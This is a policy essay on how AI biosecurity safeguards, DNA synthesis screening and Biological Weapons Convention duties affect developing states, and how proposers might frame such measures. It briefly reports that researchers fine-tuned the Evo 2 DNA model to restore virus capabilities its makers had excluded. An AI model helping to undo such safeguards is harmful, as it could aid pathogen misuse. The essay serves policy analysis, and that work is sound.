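# How AI biosecurity measures could be made acceptable to developing states: framing, benefits and the charge of co-optation

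## The measures proposed and what they would cost developing states

AI biosecurity measures are rules and tools meant to stop artificial intelligence from helping anyone make or spread dangerous pathogens or toxins. They range from a filter on a chatbot to an inspection clause in a disarmament treaty. Most developing states, meaning low- and middle-income countries, host no leading AI developer, but several of the measures would affect their laboratories, companies and ministries, and some would fail without their agreement. The measures fall into four kinds, and what a developing state would give up depends a good deal on the kind.

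### Safeguards and tests on general AI models

Developers apply these measures to their own models. For example, the American company Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release describes one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, has automatic filters that block some work in dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve medicine or weapons. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with some of those filters relaxed, and Anthropic gives it only to people and organisations it has vetted. Tests before release help the company decide how strict the filters have to be.

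AI companies can restrict access to their models without a developing state passing a law or even knowing about it, and its scientists may lose access as a result. When Anthropic widened its support for scientists in August 2026, it kept researchers in biology and chemistry on its Opus-class models, a tier below its best, and said it was building an access programme for life scientists with the US government. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some people doing beneficial work. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, after it weighs their biosafety and security controls. A public university in a poor country may lack both the service agreement and the controls.

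The US government can also cut off foreign access to AI models. In 2026 the Trump administration barred exports of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for some weeks, and Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations after the ban ended, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*. The concern was cybersecurity rather than biology, but the episode would still show a foreign ministry that its scientists need US permission to use such models.

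An exercise in the September system card suggests how useful the access could be. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered strain of *Magnaporthe oryzae*, the fungus that causes rice blast. On every measure, the best team without a plant pathologist beat one of the teams that had one. Seven of nine participants judged the task impossible without the model. For a rice-growing country with few plant pathologists, going without that help would be a serious loss. However, the exercise was small and was reported by the company selling the model. Participants also generally used a version without safeguards, so the results don't show how much of that help the public version would refuse to give.

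The burden of refused requests also changes as filters are revised, so any complaint about refusals needs a date. Anthropic began with a very broad block on biology in Fable 5, because waiting for a finer one would have delayed general release by weeks or months. It later rewrote the filter's rules to let more benign uses through. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, puts the resulting fall in diverted biology requests at roughly 85 percent.

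### Limits on biological design tools and data

Biological design tools are AI models trained on protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, and they predict or generate new sequences. The universities and companies that build them can leave dangerous sequences out of the training data, restrict who gets the model, or screen what it produces.

When developers leave data out of a model's training, a team with the skill and the data can restore at least part of the missing capability, while everyone else goes without it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes the case of Evo 2, a model of DNA whose makers set out to exclude viruses that infect humans. Other researchers later trained it further on 110 such viruses and gave it a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity.

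Going without AI tools for biology matters most where infectious disease is common. Chan and colleagues recount how scientists used protein models during the pandemic to predict viral fitness and immune escape and to speed up vaccine work, and an institute tracking dengue might well want to do the same. Writing from Singapore in *Convergence of Biotechnologies and Artificial Intelligence*, Trajano, Jeselyn and Caballero-Anthony (2025) expect Southeast Asia to gain considerably from AI in biology because of its dense populations, recurrent outbreaks and growing biotechnology sector. They also take the danger seriously, but report that the region's safety and security standards for dual-use research are nascent and vary widely between countries. A state that agreed to police its own tool builders would therefore often start from very little.

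### Synthesis screening

A design on a computer cannot infect anyone until someone turns it into a molecule. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders and customers for signs of danger before shipping, and governments can make this screening compulsory.

A state with no such company may spend little to pass the law, but its scientists still buy from abroad and may face more questions, slower deliveries or refusals. A state with a young biotechnology industry imposes the cost on its own firms and needs an agency that can check whether they comply. Benchtop machines that make DNA add to that agency's work.

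Screening is also a recurring cost, because the tools will need replacing as AI design models improve. Conventional screening has relied heavily on comparing an order with known hazardous sequences, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI can design a sequence that looks different but keeps the hazardous function.

### Reporting and verification duties

Governments carry out reporting measures themselves. Under the existing voluntary system, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans biological weapons, submit reports on their biological research programmes and the laws that govern them. *BWC at 50* (Sharma, 2025) counts 111 reports in 2025 from the treaty's 189 parties, and finds that most of the parties that did not report are in the Global South. Mozambique, speaking for the African Group, has asked for resources to build up institutions and for changes to the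 reporting forms.

Covering AI could make the forms longer. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, a piece for the UN's disarmament research institute, that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover AI-enabled risks along with threats to agriculture and materiel. Binding verification would require more, including foreign inspectors in national laboratories. It is the most intrusive of the measures, yet many developing states have been asking for it.

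### The Biological Weapons Convention and Article X

The BWC has been in force since 1975 and has no verification system. A committee of experts began to study one in 1991, and the negotiations that followed collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol. Western governments objected to on-site inspections. Sharma, of a defence think tank in New Delhi, writes that Global South states still call for a legally binding verification protocol and that Global North states still have reservations.

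BWC meetings by long practice decide by consensus, so any state, developing or not, can block a text. The same rule applied at talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, held under a different treaty. Nearly 100 countries pushed for quick adoption of binding rules, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and the meeting ended with the talks extended for two years, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Developing states' agreement is therefore necessary for a BWC decision but far from sufficient.

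Developing states base their claim to a benefit on Article X. Its first paragraph commits the parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology, and gives each party a right to take part. Parties in a position to do so must also cooperate in developing biology further to prevent disease. The second paragraph requires the parties to avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development when they apply the treaty. The article sets no sum or deadline and does not list what parties must provide. Laos has called access to scientific resources a "legal right" under the article.

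An AI filter that turns away a vaccine researcher in Accra can look like the hampering that that second paragraph tells states to avoid. A supplier government would reply that the same treaty forbids it to help anyone acquire a biological weapon. The text supports both readings, but it binds states, and the filter belongs to a company. Sharma thinks Article X cannot work without binding compliance measures, since the materials used in peaceful research can also be used in weapons.

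The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) argues the developing states' case through joint statements in disarmament talks. It was founded in 1961 by countries that wanted to stay out of the Cold War alliances, and it now has 120 members. At a BWC working group in August 2025, Uganda said on the group's behalf that COVID-19 had exposed how weakly states carry out Article X, and asked for equitable access to technical assistance. Joint statements can hide differences among members. In those talks, Iran, Mozambique and Laos stressed technical resources, while India also emphasized national laws and training for researchers and first responders. An offer that addressed every point in the joint statement could still leave out what a particular member wants.

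### Where a measure needs their consent

A company can filter its own model without asking any government, and the filter takes effect wherever the model is available. Large DNA suppliers can screen their customers in every country, and supplier states can add export controls. These measures work without developing states' consent, which makes them attractive to governments that want to act quickly.

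These measures stop working where someone else can supply the same thing. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. The surveyors looked closely at 57 of the most advanced. More than four in five had at least one open-source component, and 61.5 percent of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. A handful of governments cannot limit a field spread that widely. Synthetic DNA screening has a similar weakness, because a customer refused by one supplier can try another in a country with no screening law.

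Consent also affects how well a state carries out the commitments it has formally accepted. Sharma argues that reporting from the Global South will be hard to improve unless other governments address the grievances over verification and Article X. That is plausible, but the reporting record alone cannot prove it, because a ministry may send in nothing either because it is short of staff or because it has a grievance. Money may fix a staff shortage but probably won't resolve a grievance.

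Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement "disconnected from reality". He may well be right about a treaty, given the need for consensus. But matching national laws could narrow the gaps between suppliers without one.

### How large the risk is

Governments weighing these costs will want to know what danger the measures would reduce, and the evidence is mixed. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its coming models would reach the high-risk level for biology in its safety framework (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its September model, leads with a Critical rating in cybersecurity and states no level for biology.

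Anthropic is more explicit, setting two capability thresholds at which stricter safeguards start to apply. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold, though it admits that it is difficult to be fully confident of this. It judges, with some uncertainty, that the model has not reached the higher one.

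The results behind those judgments are mixed. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology questions, against an expert average of 0.22. But the biology experts who probed it rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. They and other testers also caught it making order-of-magnitude errors and presenting guesses as dose figures. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such mistakes, while others carried them forward, which is somewhat reassuring about the risk from novices.

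The most direct evidence on novices comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts, working on tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

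This result does not prove that AI doesn't help, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group generally got further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial was easier than real life in one respect, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

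Other studies support a higher estimate. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biosecurity tasks done entirely at a computer. According to an analysis they also cite, researchers overrate hands-on skill as a barrier. However, they know of no published study in which anyone used AI to design a novel human pathogen from start to finish and then showed in the laboratory that it worked.

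A delegation can therefore doubt the premise without being obstructive. The disagreement is largely about whether skill at on-screen tasks carries over to laboratory work. The trial that tested this used models now more than a year old, and its result may or may not hold for newer ones. A delegation can also question who does the measuring. For its CB-2 decision, Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests in-house and announced the result. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence for the decision, pointed out how much the decision depends on tests that people have to run by hand.

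## Finding out what a government wants before making an offer

Even a delegation that doubts the danger may accept a measure if it comes with something its government wants. To find out what, the measure's designer can start with the country's own statements and the joint statements of groups it belongs to, then look up the assistance it has already requested. The designer can then talk to officials, both in the capital and at the mission in Geneva, and sort the answers by who gave them, because a health ministry and a disarmament ambassador may want quite different things.

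### Reading the statements

Joint statements are a sensible place to start because member states often build on them. According to a United Nations transcript, Thailand opened a speech on chemical and biological weapons by endorsing the statements of NAM and ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. In a similar debate, Pakistan endorsed a NAM statement, then added its own warning that AI combined with the biological and chemical sciences was creating "unprecedented risks".

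The points a country raises in its own name are probably a better guide to its priorities than the statements it endorses, since speaking time is short. But a country can warn about a risk without saying what it wants. Pakistan's officials might well hear out a security argument for AI biosecurity measures, and someone would still have to ask them what they want in return.

### What diplomats said off the record

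Between June 2024 and January 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University in the United States held 35 interviews about Article X with 48 experts from 26 countries. They promised not to attribute remarks to anyone, so their findings are a useful check on the public statements.

The researchers invited 170 people and offices in 85 countries, choosing them for their expertise and for a spread of regions, incomes and politics. Eighteen interviews were with a total of 29 people who worked on or with BWC delegations, seven were with staff of international organisations, and ten were with independent experts. The outgoing chair of the BWC working group and the treaty's small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, took part. Interviewers followed a common guide but let people dwell on what mattered to them. Four researchers then labelled passages with 67 codes for features such as proposals,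 obstacles and sentiment. They focused on codes that came up in more than half of the interviews, codes that one group raised much more often than another, and some topics they had picked in advance.

Most invitations to delegations went unanswered, thirteen delegations declined, and several countries agreed and then dropped out. The researchers suspect that some delegations won't speak to an American organisation even off the record. Their list of participants has six people from the US State Department and nobody from Cuba, Iran or Venezuela, the countries that complain most about sanctions. The researchers relied on past statements and papers for views like those of these three countries. Ten of the 18 delegation interviews were with NAM members, but only four were with low-income or lower-middle-income countries.

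The researchers stress that such a sample cannot show how many governments hold a given view. The study also does not show what governments want from AI. The guide covered people's experience with assistance, the purpose of Article X, export controls and sanctions, and ways to improve matters. The researchers do not list AI among its topics or mention it in their findings. Poorer countries hoped for biotechnology equipment that would narrow the gap with richer ones. They might want AI tools too, but that is a guess until someone asks them.

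### Requests that the offers do not meet

In 2011 BWC parties agreed to set up a database where countries could post requests for assistance and offers to provide it. The researchers counted 76 requests and 30 offers. The gap in numbers matters less than the difference in content, since one good offer might serve twenty countries. Delegations told the researchers that requests tend to be for building capacity and transferring biological materials and technology, while offers tend to focus on non-proliferation and help with carrying out the treaty at home.

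This mismatch reflects an old disagreement about the treaty. Several delegations, mostly from NAM and poorer countries, saw development as part of what one participant called the "grand bargain", in which their governments gave up biological weapons in return for access to biology for peaceful purposes. Delegations from Western and richer countries more often saw the treaty as a disarmament agreement, under which assistance should concentrate on deliberate attacks. So a donor that runs a course on biosecurity law can believe it has done its duty, while the recipient still considers its request for laboratory equipment unanswered. AI biosecurity offers could easily produce the same mismatch, because help with drafting a DNA screening law is the kind of assistance donors already like to offer.

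None of the interviewees could name a successful partnership that began in the database. Several with experience on donor delegations knew of no reply to any offer posted there. Many countries instead ask the Implementation Support Unit for help, and it finds a suitable donor and introduces the two. This has reportedly produced partnerships, but the unit has few resources for the work.

In February 2026 delegates discussed combining the database and two other planned tools in a single portal, with voluntary contributions paying for its setup, according to CBW Events (2026), which covers BWC meetings. A single portal would make searching easier but would not change what donors choose to offer.

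Anyone can read the offers in the database, but only BWC parties can read the requests, so a company or charity has to go through a friendly government or the unit to find out what has been requested. It may not learn much, because governments hesitate to reveal their weaknesses and some don't know what they need. For example, a ministry may want help carrying out the treaty but not know where to begin. Helping it work that out could be more useful at first than sending equipment.

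### Export controls and sanctions

For decades, some developing states have attacked export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before shipping sensitive goods abroad. In the 1990s negotiations, a few governments called for an end to all restrictions on transfers between BWC parties. This history alone doesn't show that developing states in general want the controls gone.

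In interviews, participants broadly supported export controls, whatever their region or income group. Several, including some from Non-Aligned Movement countries, said that controls help trade by reassuring everyone that the buyer has dealt with the risks. One said that the Australia Group, a forum of supplier states that harmonises licensing rules, had in effect set a global standard, so importers know in advance what exporters will expect. The broad support deserves less weight, though, because some of the governments most opposed to the controls did not take part.

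Even people who accepted export controls complained about how exporters apply them. A country outside the Australia Group often cannot find out why an exporter refused a licence, so it can neither contest the decision nor fix the problem behind it. One NAM delegation argued that controls need not hinder legitimate work if governments run them properly, but that governments can easily manipulate them. Some delegations want the BWC to have its own export control regime, or a body that rules on disputed refusals. Opponents reply that the treaty makes these decisions a national duty, and that making them by consensus could weaken the protection.

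A supplier government that won't hand over the decision could still give its reasons and say what would change its answer. This would partly address the complaint about secrecy and should take little effort. DNA companies could do the same for customers they turn away.

Sanctions are a separate grievance because they aim to punish a government rather than manage the risk of a particular sale. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela argue that sanctions, especially American ones, keep out medical and biological supplies and so violate Article X. Several donor delegations called such claims exaggerated, pointing to exemptions for health and humanitarian goods and to data showing very few refusals.

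Both sides could be right. Official figures on refusals leave out sales that nobody tried to license, and several interviewees, some from donor countries, accepted that sellers may not want to go through the exemption process. Others said that companies fear upsetting the government of a country where they do business. Refusals that are a tiny share of a large exporter's trade could also be a large share of what one institute in Havana is trying to import.

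The argument was still going on in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The chair first kept sanctions out of the main debate and asked India to look for wording, and India and Norway then led small-group talks on it. By the end of the week, after reworking a paragraph on transfer restrictions around what earlier conferences had accepted, delegates had agreed on all but one sub-paragraph. The working group has one more session, in December.

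An AI company cannot lift sanctions, and neither can most governments, so it is worth finding out early whether sanctions matter much to the country being approached.

### How NAM members differ

The Johns Hopkins researchers warn that the most vocal opponents of export controls and sanctions do not necessarily represent NAM or poorer countries, and may overshadow issues their peers care about more. Priorities varied at the August talks. Cuba worked with Australia and the Netherlands on wording about transfers. Iran submitted a paper on prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. India wanted any verification arrangements to apply equally to all parties.

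Niger was concerned about representation and proposed that the choice of scientific experts should achieve "equitable geographical representation", not just aspire to it. The United States was the only delegation that did not agree. South Africa and Canada facilitated the discussion of a fund for the planned cooperation mechanism. This is only weak evidence of what South Africa itself wants, because a facilitator's job is to find wording that others can accept.

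For other governments, the main problem may be laboratories. Sharma cites research by the UN's disarmament institute, which found that states in the Middle East struggle to carry out biosafety and biosecurity measures because they lack funds for technical capacity.

Some developing states also give assistance. The Philippines joined Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the United Kingdom and the EU in paying for 33 experts from developing states to attend the August session. One delegation said in the Johns Hopkins interviews that it had received help with its voluntary BWC report and then shared what it learned with its neighbours. Governments like these may prefer an offer that lets them train or host others.

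NAM members have also been in open conflict. In March, Uganda delivered the Non-Aligned Movement and China's *Statement on Behalf of the Members of the Non-Aligned Movement* (2026) at a meeting on chemical weapons. The statement condemned the June 2025 attacks on Iran by Israel and the United States, as well as Iran's attacks on seven fellow NAM members, including Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The group still demanded an end to sanctions, so the common position has survived the conflict, but it is unclear how much a Gulf government would now give up to help Iran on this issue.

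### Asking in the capital

A delegate in Geneva may not know what assistance their country already receives. One independent expert told the Johns Hopkins researchers that some diplomats are unaware of technical work going on at home, so they fall back on the political position that donors neglect Article X. This is one person's opinion, but it is plausible because most assistance runs outside the BWC, through bilateral agreements, regional bodies, international organisations, charities and companies. It can reach a health ministry or a laboratory without anyone telling the disarmament mission.

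The mission may also have little time to find out. CBW Events noted that in August several delegations had only one person available most of the time, while small groups met in parallel.

Published reports don't fill the gap. BWC parties have encouraged one another since 2011 to report on their Article X work, but the researchers counted only 39 such reports, from 12 states, the EU and one donors' partnership. The reports largely leave out the work of charities and international organisations, and many interviewees admitted they don't read the reports regularly or at all.

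The designer therefore has to consult people in the capital. Laboratory heads can say which equipment they lack and which they cannot afford to maintain. Scientists know which suppliers or AI services have turned them away. The finance ministry will want to know who pays when the grant runs out. The foreign ministry can judge what the government could defend in public, including whether a foreign-funded laboratory would attract accusations of weapons work. Asking laboratories what they have given up trying to buy is also useful, because official figures leave out sales that nobody tried to license.

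Recording who wants what helps to show where an offer would please one office and do nothing for another. Free access to an AI model might please a university's biologists but matter little to an ambassador who wants a seat for the region on an expert body. In a forum that works by consensus, the ambassador can hold up the text. The opposite mistake is to win over the ambassador with a seat that the science ministry has nobody to fill.

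### A worked example

NAM members and China made the March 2026 statement at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that carries out the chemical weapons treaty. Its passage on AI makes it convenient to practise on, but because it is a group statement about chemistry, it can only supply questions to ask biology officials in a particular country. The table lists its main requests and suggests who might want each one and what a designer of AI biosecurity measures could offer in response.

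| Request | Who probably holds it | Possible offer |
|---|---|---|
| An OPCW strategy on emerging technologies, AI in particular | Foreign ministries and missions | Pay for experts from developing states to help draft an equivalent for biology |
| More capacity-building, with thanks for an AI workshop in Shanghai | Laboratories, universities, regulators | Practical training in AI for biology, in the languages people work in |
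| A mechanism for assessing needs | Technical ministries and industry | Fund an assessment in one country before settling the rest of the offer |
| A special fund for cooperation, and regular-budget money for the Africa programme | Foreign and finance ministries | Partial match: a government could pledge money for several years |
| Funded internships and junior posts at the OPCW | Foreign ministries and young professionals | Partial match: fellowships at a laboratory or AI safety institute |
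| An end to sanctions and other discriminatory restrictions | Foreign ministries of the states under sanctions | None from a company; a sanctioning government could make medical exemptions easier to use |

The Non-Aligned Movement and China make modest requests about AI. They want the strategy to cover how AI could strengthen the chemical weapons treaty, and they want further discussion with the OPCW's scientific advisers. They do not ask for access to leading AI models or object to safeguards on them. A company that offered free model access would be assuming that these governments need it. They may, but a government that has never thought about that need may not count the access as a concession.

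China's part in the statement makes it harder to interpret. The group praises two Chinese AI initiatives, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China is ready to keep sharing its AI experience, so a Western workshop would compete with an existing offer. It is also hard to tell from a joint text whether AI training is a high priority for a country such as Malawi or whether Malawi simply had no reason to object to the paragraph, so someone would have to ask its government.

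The needs assessment looks like the easiest request to meet. The group asked for it to make cooperation "more tailored and efficient", and it would also deal with the vague requests that make the BWC database so hard to use.

The group's funding requests are harder to meet. It complains that considerable sums have moved out of the OPCW's cooperation programme since 2018, and it wants a fund that can carry unspent money over to the next year. The BWC has no cooperation budget, so a donor would have to start one or pay for projects directly.

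Usually nothing on offer will meet the request on sanctions, and it is better to tell officials this than to present some other benefit as an answer to it. The remaining requests may give too little to discuss with Cuba, which also wants the fuel blockade lifted, but they might be enough for Thailand.

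## Choosing how to present the measures

A frame is the problem that a proposer says a measure will solve. For example, a proposer can say that requiring DNA suppliers to check their customers is a way to stop weapons, prevent pandemics or get honest laboratories faster service, and a different ministry is likely to handle the proposal in each case. The table compares four frames and gives typical ministries for each, though portfolios differ between countries.

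| Frame | Ministries likely to respond | Measures it can justify | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic weapons risk | Foreign affairs, defence | Filters on AI models, limits on biological design tools, synthesis screening, verification | Everyday disease, and what the state itself would gain |
| Pandemic preparedness | Health, agriculture | Disease surveillance, laboratories, biosafety rules | Deliberate misuse |
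| Fair access to technology | Science, industry, digital affairs | Vetted access to models, shared tools, training, a role in decisions | Why anyone should face a restriction |
| The state's own exposure to an outbreak | Health, interior, finance | Laboratory security, emergency plans, a national screening law | Risks that begin abroad, and duties to other countries |

### Weapons, exposure and access

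The weapons frame reflects the real reason for most of the measures. AI companies filter biology questions because they fear that someone will make a weapon, and a disarmament ambassador will understand this immediately. But the frame gives a country with no AI developer little reason to act itself. *Risky Business*, a piece from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, even advises governments in the Global South to push for regulation in the countries where companies build the models. A government that took this advice could respond to a request for cooperation by asking what the requesting government requires of its own companies.

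NTI also argues that Global South countries are themselves exposed, because gaps in health care and biosecurity leave them particularly vulnerable to outbreaks of any origin, and an incident could undermine investors' confidence in their young biotechnology industries. The point about investors might interest finance ministries, which the other frames rarely reach. Of the 141 Global South countries NTI assessed, 27 percent had a national AI strategy, and none of the strategies dealt with biosecurity. That count may well be out of date, since it seems to predate the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Some states may also cover biosecurity in a biosafety law instead.

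Officials may dislike hearing from foreigners that their health system is weak. A health minister who agrees could still decide to spend the money first on cholera, which kills people every year, rather than on preparing for an AI-enabled outbreak that may never happen.

Fair access is the frame closest to what many developing states already argue under Article X, and it is compatible with some limits. At a February 2026 panel on AI and science, covered in Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026), one speaker called it "a huge mistake" for rules to conflate open source with danger, especially for poorer research settings. The same speaker wanted developers to assess risky tools before releasing them, and to give vetted researchers access without the usual safeguards where defensive work requires it. Another panellist, a biosecurity specialist,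 thought that one authority in Delhi could not oversee India's uneven laboratories, and wanted institutions' own biosafety and information security officers to do more. A science ministry could support all of this, but it would be accepting the limits as conditions for access and would probably lose interest if the access didn't come.

Framing the measures as fair access also raises the issue of sanctions. *The United Voice of Iran and Cuba*, a Persian-language report from the Iranian news outlet YJC, describes a joint event the two countries held at the BWC talks in Geneva in August 2024. Two Iranian vaccine institutes presented their work, including hepatitis B and COVID-19 vaccines produced with Cuba, and then described the obstacles that American sanctions create. Anyone who promises fair access there will hear the same complaint, which an American proposer will find hard to answer.

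### The case for talking about pandemics

The main argument for the pandemic frame is that the same defences work whether a virus came from an animal, an accident or an attacker. These defences include laboratories that can identify an unfamiliar virus, early-warning systems, and nurses who know what to report and to whom. The health ministry can defend the spending at home because the measures are useful even if nobody ever attacks.

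In Modern Diplomacy's *Governing the Unseen*, Rimsha Malik, a researcher at a strategic studies centre in Pakistani-administered Kashmir, recommends tying AI governance to pandemic preparedness, early warning and capacity-building. She expects most states, particularly in the Global South, to find this closer to their concerns than abstract talk of restraining technology. She cites no survey or negotiation to support this, but it fits the requests in the BWC database, which tend to be for capacity.

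Health officials often have regional bodies that could take up the subject. In Southeast Asia, Trajano and colleagues suggest an ASEAN health group that deals with "all hazards and emerging threats" and a planned ASEAN network on biosafety and biosecurity. They also note that Singapore's environment agency uses AI to monitor and anticipate dengue outbreaks. A health ministry would probably be more receptive to a discussion that started with dengue forecasting than to one that started with weapons.

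Most BWC delegations in February already saw help with peaceful biology and preparation for a possible attack as reinforcing each other, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Russia has long wanted to keep the two apart, and under the consensus rule its objection could be enough to block a text. There is also some impatience with diplomats who lose sight of disease. Guthrie (2025), who writes the CBW Events reports, overheard a delegate in December remark sarcastically that people dying of preventable infections would be thankful for the hours spent naming a meeting.

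### The case against

The pandemic frame is a poor way to justify limits on AI models. Natural outbreaks start without anyone consulting a chatbot or ordering DNA, so a minister who has heard only about pandemics has no reason to want a filter on virology questions. She may have a good reason to oppose one, since it could block questions from her own vaccine researchers. The proposer then has to bring up deliberate misuse, and seems to have been holding it back.

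Presenting an AI measure as pandemic preparedness also links it to the dispute over vaccines and pathogen samples. Rich countries bought up much of the early COVID-19 vaccine supply. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States continue negotiations on the Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that in July 2026 WHO members were still negotiating what a country should get for sharing samples under the planned pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system. The AI measure would reach many of the same officials, who might withhold their agreement to gain leverage or suspect a new way of getting data from their laboratories without giving anything in return.

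Governments could also overlook the AI part of the offer. One speaker at the February panel complained that people in AI governance treat disease surveillance as a niche, while biosecurity specialists see AI as just another tool. A health ministry could accept the surveillance equipment and never pass the rest of the proposal to whoever regulates software.

On balance, the pandemic frame suits surveillance and laboratories, and the weapons frame suits screening and filters. If a package contains both kinds of measure, its designer should give both reasons from the start. The designer will lose some goodwill in the health ministry, but less than if the ministry finds out about the weapons rationale later.

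### Whose security

The older complaint about "global health security" helps explain why some governments distrust even well-meant proposals. It draws on securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues in Copenhagen developed in the 1980s and 1990s. They argued that calling something a security issue has consequences of its own. If a speaker persuades an audience that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, such as a state or a population, the speaker can justify emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The theory applies even when the threat is real, and scholars use it to examine who makes the claim, whose survival is at stake, and who has to be persuaded.

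Critics of global health security argue that rich states focus on the infections that might reach them, and so fund surveillance in poor countries more readily than clinics. A poor country that promptly reports an outbreak then faces travel restrictions and waits for vaccines that go to other countries first. In the critics' view, calling this security "global" is misleading because it mostly protects rich states.

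The criticism applies to AI biosecurity measures too. If a proposer describes a chatbot filter as protecting humanity, a ministry in Dhaka may wonder how much the company that wrote the filter's rules considered Bangladeshis, since it didn't consult anyone there.

But security language can get a president's attention and a budget that a health ministry would struggle to win alone. Developing states also use it themselves, as Pakistan did in its warning about AI. The objection is stronger when outsiders decide which threat matters and leave the country with the burden of responding. So anyone who presents a measure as protection against weapons should be able to say how it helps people in the country being asked to act.

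### Whether wording changes decisions

Experiments have shown that wording can change people's choices even when the options stay the same. In the best-known one, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, university students in North America chose between two programmes to fight an outbreak that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of 152 students, 72 percent chose the first. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described by deaths, so that 400 people would die for certain under the first. Only 22 percent chose the first.

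That is a large effect, but it is weak evidence of how a foreign ministry would respond. The students answered a hypothetical question alone, with nothing at stake and no reason to suspect a trick. The two descriptions were also equivalent, whereas a pandemic frame and a weapons frame give different reasons and often come with different benefits. No published experiment seems to have tested these frames on diplomats, or any frame for AI biosecurity on officials in developing states.

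Diplomats care a great deal about wording, but mostly as something to bargain over. At the August 2026 talks they argued over how the draft report should refer to the Tianjin guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct. According to CBW Events, Iran wanted the group to "take note" of them and the United States wanted to delete the sentence. China said that earlier drafts had used "endorse", and that "acknowledge" was as far as it could go. The United States had advocated endorsing the guidelines in 2022, according to Guthrie, who attributed the reversal to political change at home, so better wording would probably not have prevented it.

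A proposer can still run a cheap test by giving some officials and laboratory heads one version of a short summary and others a second version, then asking each reader what the measure would require of them and who would benefit. Twenty readers are too few to measure a modest difference in support, but enough to show if half of them think, for example, that a screening tool will send their order records to a foreign government.

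### A hidden purpose in Pakistan

Choosing a frame is legitimate as long as the proposer doesn't conceal what the measure is for. The best evidence on concealment comes from Pakistan. In 2011 the CIA had health workers try to obtain DNA from children in a compound in Abbottabad, hoping to prove that Osama bin Laden was hiding there. Medical News Today's *How a covert CIA operation led to vaccine hesitancy in Pakistan* explains that the workers posed as hepatitis B vaccinators without the knowledge or consent of Pakistan's health authorities. The public found out that July. ZME Science's *How a CIA sham meant to hunt down Osama bin Laden* recounts that the Taliban then began a propaganda campaign against vaccines and vaccinators, including edicts that linked genuine vaccination campaigns to CIA espionage.

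Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust*, estimated the damage using difference-in-differences. Their data came from a national household survey covering children born between January 2010 and July 2012. They compared the change in vaccination between earlier and later groups of children in districts where Islamist parties had strong support with the change in districts where those parties had little. If vaccination would otherwise have followed the same trend in both kinds of district, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the scandal.

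Vaccination rates fell 23 to 39 percent in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to districts at the 10th. An earlier version of *In Vaccines We Trust* reports a decline of 12 to 20 percent for each standard deviation of support, which is a different measure, so the two ranges don't conflict. The decline was larger for girls than for boys, according to a press release on Medical Xpress (2021).

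These figures compare districts, so they do not estimate the fall in Pakistan as a whole. They also combine the effects of the ruse and the Taliban's campaign. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers say that the disclosure made existing rumours more credible. Their summary for a Warwick University magazine, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), adds that groups trying to spread mistrust can magnify the harm from such events.

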